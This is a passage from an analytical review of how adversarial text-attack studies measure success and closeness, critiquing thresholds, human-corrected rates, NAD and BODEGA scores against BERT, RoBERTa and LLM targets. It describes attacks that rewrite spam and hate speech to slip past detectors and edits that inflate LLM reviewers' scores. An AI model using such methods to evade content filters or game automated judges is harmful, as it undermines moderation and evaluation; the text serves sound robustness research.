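| TFAdjusted's limits | 10.6% | 12.0% |

GeneticAttack's search did better both times, although under the strict limits it needed about 4,430 queries per text, compared with TextFooler's 27. (The 91.1% doesn't match the 86.6% in the main results for the same attack and dataset, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) TextFooler's original paper had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's because it used a looser constraint, with a minimum word similarity of 0.5 instead of GeneticAttack's 0.75.

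These results are strong evidence that lenient constraints produced much of these attacks' reported success. Changing the search moved the success rate by one to four percentage points, while changing the constraints moved it by about 80. The results are weaker evidence that BERT is robust, because TFAdjusted only replaces words with near-synonyms, and its 10.6% success rate is still a lower bound. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the synonym attacks of the time and add that their constraints won't suit every situation.

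The thresholds also reject some valid changes. In a random sample of ten attempts on film reviews, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which TFAdjusted was right to forbid. In another review, TextFooler replaced "clever bits" with "clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted found the more sensible "clever traits". But TextFooler also changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably still take as faint praise, and TFAdjusted found no acceptable way to attack that review. Some of TextFooler's other texts may also have preserved the meaning despite the average rating of 3.28, and a stricter threshold can remove those too.

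### Success corrected by human ratings

One way to avoid this problem is to run the attack with loose limits and let people decide which successes count. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, call the result the "real attack success rate":

real success rate = success rate × share of successful texts that people accept.

Five annotators rated how similar in meaning the two texts in each pair were, on a scale from 1 to 4, for up to 100 pairs per attack and dataset. A pair counted as valid if its average rating was at least 2.5. The attacks targeted versions of RoBERTa. The table shows TextFooler with two measures of sentence similarity, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and the researchers' own Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE).

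| Dataset | USE: success | USE: corrected | SPE: success | SPE: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Film sentences (Rotten Tomatoes) | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

The paper's summary states that up to 70% of adversarial texts should be thrown out, but on Yelp the fall in attack success from 90.5% to 7.2% implies that the annotators rejected 92%. With 100 rated pairs, a corrected rate could be off by up to nine points in either direction, too little to explain the differences between USE and SPE on the two review datasets.

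Herel and colleagues argue that the main problem is the similarity measure, not the threshold, which Morris and colleagues blamed. USE gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold that rejects the first change also rejects the second. SPE gives 0.63 and 0.95, so a threshold can reject the first and accept the second. SPE averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled data. This training pushes apart words associated with different labels.

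SPE has an advantage on reviews because its training data included Yelp reviews and SST-2, which is made from Rotten Tomatoes sentences. But it also improved results on tweets, so training on reviews can't fully explain the improvement.

TFAdjusted's strict thresholds greatly reduce the corrected rate. With SPE, the rate on film-review sentences was 61.4% for TextFooler and 11.8% for TFAdjusted. Nearly all of TFAdjusted's texts were valid, but for about half of the inputs, TextFooler found a text that the annotators accepted and TFAdjusted did not. With USE, TFAdjusted's success rate was 0.3% even before the correction.

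However, the annotators used a much more lenient standard than Morris and colleagues did. They judged whether the texts had a similar meaning, with instructions to ignore typos and grammar, and 2.5 is only the midpoint between "disagree" and "agree". The stricter question would probably have lowered the corrected rates.

The success rate can be higher if the altered text only has to keep its original label. In HydraText's test, five film fans judged the sentiment of altered film-review sentences, and the majority matched the original sentiment in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying this by HydraText's success rate of 86.1% gives a corrected rate of about 67%. The same calculation gives 56% for the particle swarm attack.

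Unlike the exhaustive curve, the corrected rate can rise when the automatic constraint becomes more selective. On Yelp, replacing USE with SPE lowered TextFooler's raw success by three points but raised the corrected rate fivefold. TextFooler stops at the first text that changes the label and passes the similarity check. If that text is invalid, the attack counts as a failure after correction, even if a valid alternative existed. A better check rejects the invalid text, so the search continues and can find a valid one. The corrected rate is therefore another lower bound, this time on how often a valid adversarial text exists.

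### A language model's score as the limit

Some newer attacks use language models both to write the altered text and to judge how close it is to the original. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Dynamic Deceptor. The same language model explains why the target gave a message its label, turns the explanation into instructions, rewrites the message and scores the result for similarity from 1 to 10. If the new version fails to fool the target or scores below a threshold, the system tries again, for up to eight rounds.

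The researchers describe the threshold as a way to trade attack success against similarity. They set it at 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama-3-70B, and also tested both models at 5 and 7. This table combines those tests with the main results for Llama at 6. The LIAR dataset consists of false political statements.

| Messages | GPT-4o, 5 | GPT-4o, 7 | Llama, 5 | Llama, 6 | Llama, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
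| SMS spam | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 63.5% | 40.6% |
| Hate speech | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| False statements (LIAR) | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For GPT-4o, success on spam and hate speech rose when the limit became stricter, which could never happen with an exhaustive attack. Sultana and colleagues attribute this to variation in the model's output. Their main results support that explanation. With GPT-4o at the same threshold of 7, they give 75.0% for toxic comments and 65.5% for false statements, so two results for the same setting differ by six points, more than most of the differences between thresholds. Each dataset in the table had only about 100 messages.

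The thresholds of 5 and 6 gave almost identical results because Llama never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5. It gave dissimilar texts a 1 or 2 and similar ones at least a 6, so any threshold from 3 to 6 accepts the same texts. A ten-point scale may have only a few thresholds that differ in practice, and finding them requires looking at the scores.

The attack works consistently across thresholds on hate speech, but Llama's success on spam fell by 23 points between thresholds 6 and 7. The researchers' conclusion that the attack is consistent across thresholds is therefore too broad. They also tested only two or three thresholds per model, all in the middle of the scale, so the results don't show what would happen at 8 or 9.

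A more serious doubt about the flat results for hate speech is that most of the successes behind a rate near 100% may be correct classifications. In one example, the system was instructed to remove any hateful or offensive language, and it replaced a slur in a tweet with the word "person". The target no longer labelled the tweet as hateful, which may have been correct. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the altered messages often seemed less aggressive. A judge that checks for the same general message can accept such a change at any of these thresholds, so it can still be counted as a successful attack.

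The spam results are more convincing. One altered SMS mentioned a made-up change to the recipient's billing but kept the phone number that the spammer wanted people to call. Its cosine similarity with the original under USE was only 0.29, yet it would still serve the spammer's purpose.

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses a similarity threshold as a stopping rule. Its attack replaces words one at a time until a substitute model changes its label or the text's similarity to the original falls below the threshold. Without the threshold, the attack can change the text far too much. But the threshold can also end a search too early, because one poor replacement may push similarity below it when another synonym would have kept it above.

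A strict check on meaning doesn't always bring success close to zero. Sharma and colleagues attacked models that answer questions from a supplied document, and required the original and altered questions to entail each other. Across five small open models and three datasets, two methods that replace words succeeded on 0% to 27% of the questions the model originally answered faithfully. A version of SECA, which rewrites the whole question, succeeded on 15% to 61%. Against GPT-5-mini, another version of SECA succeeded on 24% to 25% of questions in two datasets and 70% in the third.

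Morris and colleagues left open how well models withstand paraphrases that really preserve the meaning, and these results suggest an answer. The low success rates of strict synonym attacks reflect both the strength of the models and the limits of replacing single words.

The 70% needs careful interpretation because of what counts as a failure. The documents in that dataset deliberately contradict common knowledge, and a model fails if it answers with the truth instead of the document's claim. Refusals also count as failures and made up about 23% of the successful attacks by this version of SECA.

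Sharma and colleagues also tested an attack that leaves the question intact and adds at most three tokens at the end. On the same dataset, it succeeded on 82% of questions against the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, compared with 20% for the better of the two word-replacement methods. The researchers treat the added tokens as having no meaning and warn that the two results aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a three-edit limit that allowed insertions would not make this model safe.

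## Combining success and distance in one number

Suppose attack P changes 50% of a model's predictions with one edit each, and attack Q changes 90% with three edits each. Q succeeds more often, but P stays closer to the originals. Several research teams have combined success and distance in a single score to rank such attacks, though the ranking depends on the formula.

### Two formulas called NAD

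Fursov and colleagues proposed the normalised accuracy drop (NAD) in their paper on CASCADA, the attack that combines gradient descent with a learned edit distance. Each changed prediction earns a credit of

(L − W)/(L − 1),

where W is the number of edits and L is the length of the longer of the two sequences. An unchanged prediction earns nothing. NAD is the average credit over the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

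In their next paper, on DILMA, Fursov and colleagues kept the name but changed the credit to 1/W. They also averaged over all inputs, including those the model had already misclassified. They used this version again in 2021, in their paper on text classifiers and their study of bank models.

For sequences of ten tokens, the two formulas rank P and Q in opposite orders.

| Attack | Predictions changed | Edits each | First formula | Later formula |
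|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 1 | 0.50 × 9/9 = 0.50 | 0.50/1 = 0.50 |
| Q | 90% | 3 | 0.90 × 7/9 = 0.70 | 0.90/3 = 0.30 |

The two formulas match at one edit and at L − 1 edits, but the later one gives less credit for every number of edits in between. Only the earlier one depends on sequence length.

| Edits | First formula, 10 tokens | First formula, 200 tokens | Later formula, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
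| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

A success with TextFooler's average of about thirteen replacements per IMDB review earns 0.94 under the first formula and 0.08 under the later one.

Both formulas are weighted averages of the success–distance curve, which explains why they disagree. Let S(k) be the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds with at most k edits. If every sequence has length L, the first formula is the plain average of S(1), S(2), and so on up to S(L − 1), because a success with W edits counts at L − W of those L − 1 limits. The later formula equals

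S(1)/2 + S(2)/6 + S(3)/12 + S(4)/20 + …,

where the weight on a limit of k edits is 1/(k(k + 1)) and all the weights add up to 1.

Q has a success rate of zero at limits of one or two edits and 90% at limits of three or more. Seven of the nine limits from one to nine edits are three or more, so the first formula gives Q a score of 7/9 × 0.90 = 0.70. In the later formula, the limits of one and two edits carry two-thirds of the weight, so Q scores 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.30.

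Both sets of weights are hard to defend in general. The first formula gives a limit of nine edits in ten tokens at least as much weight as a limit of one, although nine edits would usually change the correct label. The later formula puts half its weight on single edits, which may suit short headlines but is very strict for long reviews.

### The CASCADA results

Fursov and colleagues used the first formula to compare four attacks on a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The table shows the results for two of the three datasets.

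| Attack | News: accuracy drop | News: normalised WER | News: NAD | Gender: accuracy drop | Gender: normalised WER | Gender: NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.66 | 0.704 | 0.274 | 0.40 | 0.561 | 0.334 |
| MCMC walk | 0.72 | 0.757 | 0.270 | 0.55 | 0.719 | 0.333 |
| CASCADA | 0.62 | 0.385 | 0.494 | 0.32 | 0.198 | 0.426 |
| HotFlip | 0.67 | 0.218 | 0.723 | 0.26 | 0.100 | 0.623 |

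On the news headlines, the MCMC attack lowered accuracy the most and had the lowest NAD. HotFlip's accuracy drop was five points smaller, but its NAD was more than twice as high. Fursov and colleagues conclude that NAD gives too much weight to WER.

That criticism is not convincing for the news data. The MCMC attack's normalised WER of 0.757 means it changed about three-quarters of the average headline, so the correct topic probably often changed too. The criticism is more reasonable for the card data, where the MCMC attack lowered accuracy twice as much as HotFlip did and a client's purchases don't determine their gender. Yet the formula they adopted next is stricter. Seven edits in a history of ten transactions score 0.33 under the first formula and 0.14 under the later one.

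Normalised WER ranged from 0.100 to 0.757 across the three datasets, although the researchers say they kept WER similar across the four attacks. The accuracy drop alone is therefore not enough to rank the attacks, and the ranking depends heavily on how the score treats distance. The exception is the third dataset, of health insurance records, where any sensible score would put HotFlip first because it had both the largest accuracy drop (0.92) and the lowest normalised WER (0.464).

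HotFlip's NAD is higher than its accuracy drop on both datasets in the table. One reason is that NAD covers only inputs the model originally got right, while the accuracy drop covers all inputs. The gap is much larger on the gender data, probably because it has only two labels, so changing a wrong prediction corrects it and reduces the accuracy drop.

Limiting CASCADA to one type of edit on the news data hardly affected its accuracy drop, which stayed between 0.59 and 0.62. NAD, however, fell from 0.492 to 0.382 when the attack could only add tokens, 0.366 when it could only replace them and 0.333 when it could only swap them. Swaps scored lowest partly because WER, the distance used, counts a swap of two neighbouring tokens as two edits.

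### DILMA before and after adversarial training

Adversarial training means adding adversarial sequences with their correct labels to a model's training data. Fursov and colleagues retrained their target models with 5,000 such sequences and used the later formula to compute NAD before and after retraining. The DILMA figures are for the version that samples its output.

| Dataset | HotFlip, before | HotFlip, after | DILMA, before | DILMA, after |
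|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Questions | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Health records | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Card transactions (age) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Card transactions (gender) | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

On every dataset, HotFlip scored higher before retraining and lower afterwards. The paper gives a single WER for each attack because retraining did not affect it. The falls in NAD therefore came from fewer changed predictions. The unchanged WER also suggests that the attacks didn't adapt to the retrained models. The results are good evidence that HotFlip's usual changes are easy to learn, but an attacker who trained a new substitute model might do better.

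HotFlip's 0.78 on news and its 0.723 in the CASCADA paper aren't comparable, because they come from different formulas and different target models.

The later formula works only if every attack changes at least one token, because 1/W is undefined when W is 0. The paper's own averages show that this wasn't always the case. WER counts whole edits, so an average below 1 means that some sequences stayed the same. HotFlip averaged 0.96 on SST-2. The DeepFool and FGSM attacks averaged 0.70 and 0.33 on the age data, so FGSM left at least two-thirds of those histories unchanged.

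This probably didn't distort the scores much. An unchanged sequence can't change the prediction, so the natural solution is to give it zero credit, and the published figures are consistent with that. But the researchers also treat an average WER close to 1 as a good result in itself, and an attack could average exactly 1 by leaving half its sequences unchanged and making two edits in each of the others.

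In the 2021 experiments on RoBERTa, Fursov and colleagues compared DILMA with several other attacks, including the synonym attack PWWS. These figures are for DILMA with its distance term.

| Dataset | PWWS: accuracy drop | PWWS: NAD before / after | DILMA: accuracy drop | DILMA: NAD before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.02 | 0.018 / 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.022 / 0.004 |
| Assistant requests | 0.15 | 0.142 / 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.241 / 0.131 |
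| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.16 | 0.156 / 0.068 | 0.41 | 0.208 / 0.172 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.10 | 0.102 / 0.072 | 0.13 | 0.052 / 0.020 |

On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, DILMA lowered accuracy more than PWWS did, but its NAD was only half as high. On news, it lowered accuracy more than four times as much as PWWS, but its NAD was only slightly higher. The paper describes DILMA as resistant to adversarial training, and its results on SST-2 support this description. On the assistant requests, its score nearly halved after retraining but stayed well ahead of that of PWWS. On the other two datasets, its score fell by more than 60%, and PWWS did better after retraining.

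The researchers also used NAD to choose DILMA's settings. The grid in the first DILMA paper has 11,000 combinations of settings, while HotFlip has no settings to tune. This gives DILMA an advantage in any comparison by NAD, and the researchers might have chosen different settings if they had used a different score.

### A more successful attack with a lower score

The later formula can give a more successful attack a lower score, as in the study of bank models by Fursov and colleagues. On the credit-default data, the gradient attack that appends six transactions left only 44% of predictions unchanged, yet its NAD was 0.10. The sampling attack that replaces transactions left 78% unchanged, and its NAD was 0.15.

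The sampling attack made almost as many edits on average (5.74). Its NAD was 0.15, with 22% of predictions changed. Each changed prediction therefore contributed about 0.68 on average, so many of them must have needed only one edit, which the average WER doesn't show. That average includes failed attempts, which probably account for most of the high edit counts, so dividing 0.22 by 5.74 would underestimate NAD at about 0.04.

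The researchers fixed the number of transactions that the append-only attack added, so its NAD could not exceed 1/6, or 0.17, even if it changed every prediction. When the attacker could see the target model, the attack changed 86% of predictions and scored 0.14. On the Age 1 data with the same access, appending four transactions and replacing an average of 2.51 both changed every prediction. Appending scored 0.25, its maximum, while replacing scored 0.70, even though appending is the attack a client could actually carry out.

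When an attack always makes the same number of edits, its NAD must equal the share of changed predictions divided by that number, so readers can also check the published figures. Nine of the eleven append-only results in the main test match to two decimal places, and another is off by less than 0.01. The exception is the sampling attack that appends two transactions to Age 2 histories one at a time. The paper reports that 12% of predictions were unchanged, which implies a NAD of 0.44. It lists a NAD of 0.39, which implies that 22% were unchanged.

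One of the two figures must be wrong. If the NAD is correct, the attack changed 78% of predictions, and the claim of at least 80% success with two edits or fewer loses its only support in the main test.

### Adding the two instead of multiplying

A translation has no single label that an attack can change, so Michel and colleagues measure how much worse it gets. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, q the similarity between the original translation and a reference translation by a person, and q′ the same figure for the translation of the altered sentence. The relative loss of translation quality is

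d = (q − q′)/q,

or 0 if the translation didn't get worse. Dividing by q makes the loss comparable between languages that are easy and hard to translate. The combined score is

S = s + d.

A score above 1 means that d is larger than 1 − s, so the translation lost more than the source sentence did.

Michel and colleagues measured both similarities with chrF, the score based on shared runs of characters, and changed three words per sentence. These results are for a French-to-English LSTM model that reads whole words.

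| Attack | Source similarity s | Relative loss d | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |
| Any replacement word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 |
| Nearby replacement word | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |

An unchanged sentence has s = 1 and d = 0, so it scores 1. That is the same score as the attack that can use any replacement word, and higher than the score of the attack limited to nearby words. A sentence with nothing in common with the original has s = 0 and can't score above 1 either. The useful information is how far a score is above 1, but a reader who expects a scale from 0 to 1 could easily mistake 0.93 for an excellent result.

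Swapped letters scored between 1.03 and 1.10 across all twelve combinations of language and model tested. Nearby words never scored above 1, and unrestricted replacement did so only once, at 1.005.

Swapped letters come out ahead partly because chrF is lenient towards typos. The sum also assumes that losing 0.1 of chrF in French is as bad as losing 10% of translation quality in English. In one of the paper's examples, scrambling "était" and "Juillet" in "C'était en Juillet 1969" removed the month from the translation. The measured loss was still zero, because the new translation matched the reference no worse than the original translation did. S was 0.54, so the paper lists the attack as a failure despite the missing month.

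Michel and colleagues recommend reporting s and d separately and suggest S only for cases where a single number is needed.

### Multiplying by a similarity score

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduces the BODEGA score for attacks on models that detect misinformation. An unchanged prediction scores 0, and a changed one scores

meaning similarity × character similarity.

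A trained model called BLEURT measures semantic similarity. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the character edit distance to the length of the longer text. Apart from a small rescaling, this is the same as the credit in the first NAD formula, with characters as tokens.

The paper argues for this score because nobody knows which similarity threshold would guarantee that a news article keeps its correct label. The score counts every successful attack and grades how similar the altered article is to the original. The table shows results for four attacks on models that detect politically biased news, averaged over four target models.

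| Attack | Predictions changed | Meaning | Characters | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| TextFooler | 77% | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| SCPN (paraphrases) | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Multiplication solves the problem of unchanged inputs by scoring them 0. It also gives almost no credit to SCPN, which changed most predictions by producing texts with little resemblance to the originals. But a good paraphrase would lose credit too, scoring only 0.38 if it had a meaning similarity of 0.95 and a character similarity of 0.40.

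Combined scores are also easy to misread. The paper's discussion says that DeepWordBug works in 25% of cases on this task and 26% on fact-checking, but those figures are its BODEGA scores. The attack changed 33% and 31% of predictions, respectively.

Partial credit makes little sense when an altered text either keeps its correct label or loses it. An average similarity of 0.5 could mean that half the texts are perfect and half are useless, or that all of them are doubtful. The attack that Fazla and colleagues tested on fact-checking data would score about 0.81, although human raters found that only 7% of the sampled texts kept their meaning.

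The score can also be too harsh. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that ranked six teams by their average BODEGA score over five tasks and three target models. The last-place team replaced letters with lookalikes, such as "l" with "1", but human raters ranked its texts high for preserving the content. The raters saw only successful attacks, so the team may have come last partly because it had fewer of them.

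### The exchange rate between edits and success

Every combined score determines how much more often an attack must succeed to make up for extra edits. The table shows how often an attack with three edits must succeed to tie with one that succeeds 50% of the time with one edit. In the table, similarity is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the sequence length, and failed attempts make as many edits as successful ones.

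| Score | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First NAD formula, or success × similarity | 64% | 51% |
| Success + similarity | 70% | 52% |
| Later NAD formula | impossible (150%) | impossible (150%) |
| Success rate with a limit of three edits | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate with a limit of two edits | impossible | impossible |

A plain success rate under a hard limit on edits also weighs success against distance. It gives full credit to any successful attack within the limit and none to an attack that goes even one edit over. Readers can see the limit and judge whether it suits the data, while the assumption behind a NAD of 0.30 is much harder to see.

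The exchange rate is easy to justify when edits and successes both have a monetary value, as in the work of Kireev and colleagues on the profits of fraud. Suppose a successful attack is worth $100 and each edit costs $10. P then earns an average of $50 − $10 = $40 per attempt, and Q earns $90 − $30 = $60. If an edit costs $30, P earns $20 and Q earns nothing. The two attacks earn the same at $20 per edit, so an analyst only needs to know whether an edit costs more or less than that to tell which attack is the greater threat.

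Most text offers no standard way to weigh distance against success, so a single score depends as much on the weights its designer chose as on the attacks. Reporting success and distance separately, as *One Word is Enough* (2026) does for attacks on search rankings, lets readers choose their own weights.

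## How attack papers report success and closeness

Even when a paper reports success and distance separately, both figures depend on which inputs the researchers count, how many edits they allow and how often the attacker may query the model. Papers differ on all three. For example, the attack TextHoaxer fooled BERT on 27% of film-review sentences in one paper and 94% in another.

### What counts as a success

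Suppose a model classifies 80% of test inputs correctly before an attack and 20% afterwards. Published definitions give three different success rates.

| Definition of success | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 80 − 20 | 60 |
| Wrong predictions after the attack, as a share of all inputs | 100 − 20 | 80% |
| Newly wrong predictions, as a share of the inputs the model first got right | (80 − 20)/80 | 75% |

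If a model is 80% accurate before an attack, measuring success as the share of all inputs misclassified afterwards gives 20% to an attack that never works. Measuring it as the fall in accuracy gives only 80 points to an attack that always works. Dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of inputs the model originally classified correctly gives the right values, 0% and 100%. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) follows this convention by attacking only inputs that the model classifies correctly.

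Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, defines success as the fall in accuracy, but the results in the paper divide that fall by the original accuracy. A drop from 78% to 18.9% appears as 75.8%, not 59.1. The choice affects one of the paper's main claims, that success exceeded 50% against every model. BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 90.4% to 42.3%, which is 53.2% after the division but only 48.1 points. (With a stricter grammar filter, it was below 50% either way.)

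*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates of 25% against ChatGPT and 61% against GPT-3, and concludes that more accurate models resist attacks better. Its formula for the success rate divides by all inputs. If the paper applied that formula literally, part of this relationship is automatic, because a less accurate model starts with more errors and these count as successes. Counting only the inputs each model first got right would give about 18% and 52%, so the conclusion would still hold for these two models.

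The problem is more serious when a model is already inaccurate before the attack. Liang and colleagues describe success only as the proportion of "successfully misclassified examples". Gemma 3, a small language model from Google, classified just 19.6% of Yahoo questions correctly before any attack, and PivotAttack's success rate against it was 88.7%. If that rate includes the 80.4% of questions the model already got wrong, the attack fooled it on only 42% of the questions it had classified correctly. The other results are consistent with this reading, because the success rate is higher than the model's original error rate in all 320 combinations of attack, model and dataset, sometimes only slightly. That isn't proof, since effective attacks could produce the same pattern.

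### Averages that punish success

Most papers average the distance over successful attacks only, which makes an attack look worse when it succeeds on hard inputs. Suppose attacks A and B each try 100 inputs. A succeeds on 40, with an average of 1.5 edits. B matches A on those 40 and also succeeds on 40 more, with five edits each. B's average is

(40 × 1.5 + 40 × 5)/80 = 3.25,

more than twice A's, although B is never worse on any input.

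The effect can be large. *LBA* reports results for TextFooler against BERT on short news items under three query limits. The last column is calculated from the other two figures.

| Query limit | Success | Words changed, all successes | Words changed, newly successful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.1% | 6.3% | – |
| 200 | 36.2% | 10.2% | 13.4% |
| 300 | 55.9% | 14.4% | 22.1% |

TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so raising the limit shouldn't affect texts where it had already succeeded. If so, the average more than doubled only because the higher limit let TextFooler complete attacks that needed more replacements.

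To fix this, Yoo and colleagues compared distances only on inputs where every attack succeeded. A and B would then correctly tie at 1.5 edits. But this set contains only the easier inputs, and it shrinks whenever researchers add a weak attack to the comparison. Researchers can instead take the median over all inputs, counting each failure as a larger distance than any success. B's median is then five edits, while A has no finite median because it fails on more than half of the inputs.

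*LBA* makes distances much easier to compare for attacks that see only the model's label. It starts all five attacks from the same kind of heavily altered text, which already fools the model, so they succeed equally often and differ only in how close they get to the original. However, the shared success rate reflects the starting method and does not show which attack is better at fooling the model.

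TextFooler and TextBugger, which use confidence scores, don't share that starting point. The researchers leave either one out of the quality comparison when its success rate is more than 20% below the others. That is reasonable for the news items under the smallest query limit, where TextFooler would otherwise have ranked ahead of LBA because it changed 6.3% of words and LBA changed 14.3%, even though TextFooler succeeded on only 16% of texts and LBA on 78%.

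The cut-off is arbitrary, though, and the same bias remains among the attacks that pass it. Against an LSTM on news items, with 300 queries, TextFooler succeeded on 75.0% of texts and LBA on 87.5%, which is close enough to compare. TextFooler changed slightly fewer words (14.8% against 14.9%) and had a higher sentence similarity (0.880 against 0.869). The similarity figures contradict the paper's statement that LBA had the highest similarity throughout, but they don't show that TextFooler is better, because LBA's average may include harder texts. Comparing the two attacks on the texts where both succeeded would settle the question.

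### Four recent studies

Recent papers mostly report the same kinds of figures but define them differently. The table covers PivotAttack, LBA, a 2025 study of language models that review scientific papers, and *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). *RL-ATTACK* uses reinforcement learning to train a network that suggests replacement tokens. USE is the Universal Sentence Encoder.

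| Study | Success | Distance | Similarity | Queries | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking the Reviewer*, 2025 | total review score rises by at least 1 | characters changed, in altered sentences only | BERTScore | 25–69 on average | 71–92% success |
| Liang and colleagues, March 2026 | share of examples misclassified | words changed | USE, for one model and dataset | limit of 100, with extra tests at 50–500 | BERT: 9.7% success on Yelp reviews (1.0% of words), 47.5% on film sentences (5.9%) |
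| *LBA*, July 2026 | success rate, shared by all label-only attacks | words changed | USE | limits of 50–1,000, depending on the dataset | BERT, smallest limits: 97.1% on Yelp reviews (8.2% of words), 90.7% on film sentences (14.0%) |
| Chen and colleagues, November 2026 | after-attack accuracy | tokens changed, at most three | USE | 13–16 on average | BERT: accuracy of 0.8–2.0% on sentence pairs (3.0–5.1% of tokens) |

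The two results for Yelp reviews, 9.7% and 97.1%, are both for BERT. LBA had 200 queries per review instead of 100, but PivotAttack's limit on distance probably matters more. LBA has no such limit, so its attacks count as successes however many words they change. PivotAttack changed an average of 1.0% of words in the few reviews it attacked successfully. At 133 words per review, that is little more than one word, so a single replacement was enough for most of them.

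The attacks have almost the same similarity scores on these long reviews. PivotAttack and five other attacks all had USE similarities between 99.3% and 99.5%, even though TextHoaxer changed more than three times the share of words that PivotAttack did.

*Breaking the Reviewer* reduces this problem by measuring distance and similarity only in sentences that changed. DeepWordBug altered 0.9% of the characters in those sentences, TextFooler 7.6% and BERT-Attack 13.6%. But these figures don't show how many sentences each attack altered. BERT-Attack's average BERTScore was 0.983, although in the paper's example the attack changed "implicit" to "explicit" in the phrase "implicit relation discovery".

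A larger problem is that the study's definition of success can count random variation in scores as a successful attack. A paper has no single correct score, so the researchers compare the total of eight scores, each from 1 to 10, before and after the attack. They ran the reviewing models at a temperature of 0.3, which lets the output vary between runs, so even an unchanged paper could get a higher score the second time. The attack also searches through dozens of versions for the highest total. TextFooler averaged 47 queries against GPT-4o-mini and succeeded on 89% of papers. If rescoring an unchanged paper had a 5% chance of raising the total by a point, at least one of 47 rescorings would raise it 91% of the time.

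The 5% is only an illustration, and the edits may well have had an effect. But the significance test compares scores before and after the attack, so it can't separate the effect of the edits from the effect of choosing the best score. Scoring each unchanged paper equally often and keeping the highest total would be a suitable control.

The attack by Chen and colleagues left BERT with so little accuracy that the definition of success hardly matters. On SNLI, accuracy fell to 2.03%, which is a success rate of about 98% whether the denominator is all inputs or only those BERT first got right. The distance is harder to interpret. The attack changes only the second sentence of each pair, which averages about eight words in SNLI. Since 5.1% of its words would be less than one word, the researchers must have divided by a longer text, probably both sentences together.

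The listed figure for TextFooler is 18.5%, which would be about one and a half words in an eight-word text. Changing the same number of words in a 20-token text would give about 7%. Most of TextFooler's apparent disadvantage on this measure may therefore come from text length.

The attack's training reward can combine the fall in the model's confidence with USE similarity, but Chen and colleagues gave similarity a weight of zero in these tests, so only the three-token limit kept the altered text close to the original. In one example, the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", which a reader would take for a typo. But replacing "asleep" with "awake" could change the correct answer, and neither the training reward nor after-attack accuracy distinguishes such a change from a mistake by the model.

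### Checking that the label still holds

*LBA* addresses this problem by using GPT-4o to label the altered texts. It calls the share that gets the original label the consistency rate.

The check can reveal differences between attacks with the same success rate. On full-length IMDB reviews under the smallest query limit, LBA and an older genetic attack, HLA, both had a success rate of 87.3%, but GPT-4o gave the original label to 91.9% of LBA's texts and only 61.0% of HLA's. Multiplying the two figures gives a corrected success rate of about 80% for LBA and 53% for HLA. On film-review sentences, LBA changed 14.0% of the words and TextHoaxer 21.6%, but their texts were about equally likely to keep the original label, with consistency rates of 66.2% and 66.1%.

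GPT-4o isn't an independent judge, however, because LBA also fooled a small version of it on 72% of film sentences. When the judge disagrees with the original label, the attack may have changed the text's correct label, or the altered text may have fooled the judge too. Conversely, a judge can match the original label by guessing, and with only two labels it would do so for about half of all meaningless reviews. For news items, a few surviving words can reveal the topic. GPT-4o gave 87.4% of LBA's altered news items their original topic but rated only 15.5% of them as fully understandable.

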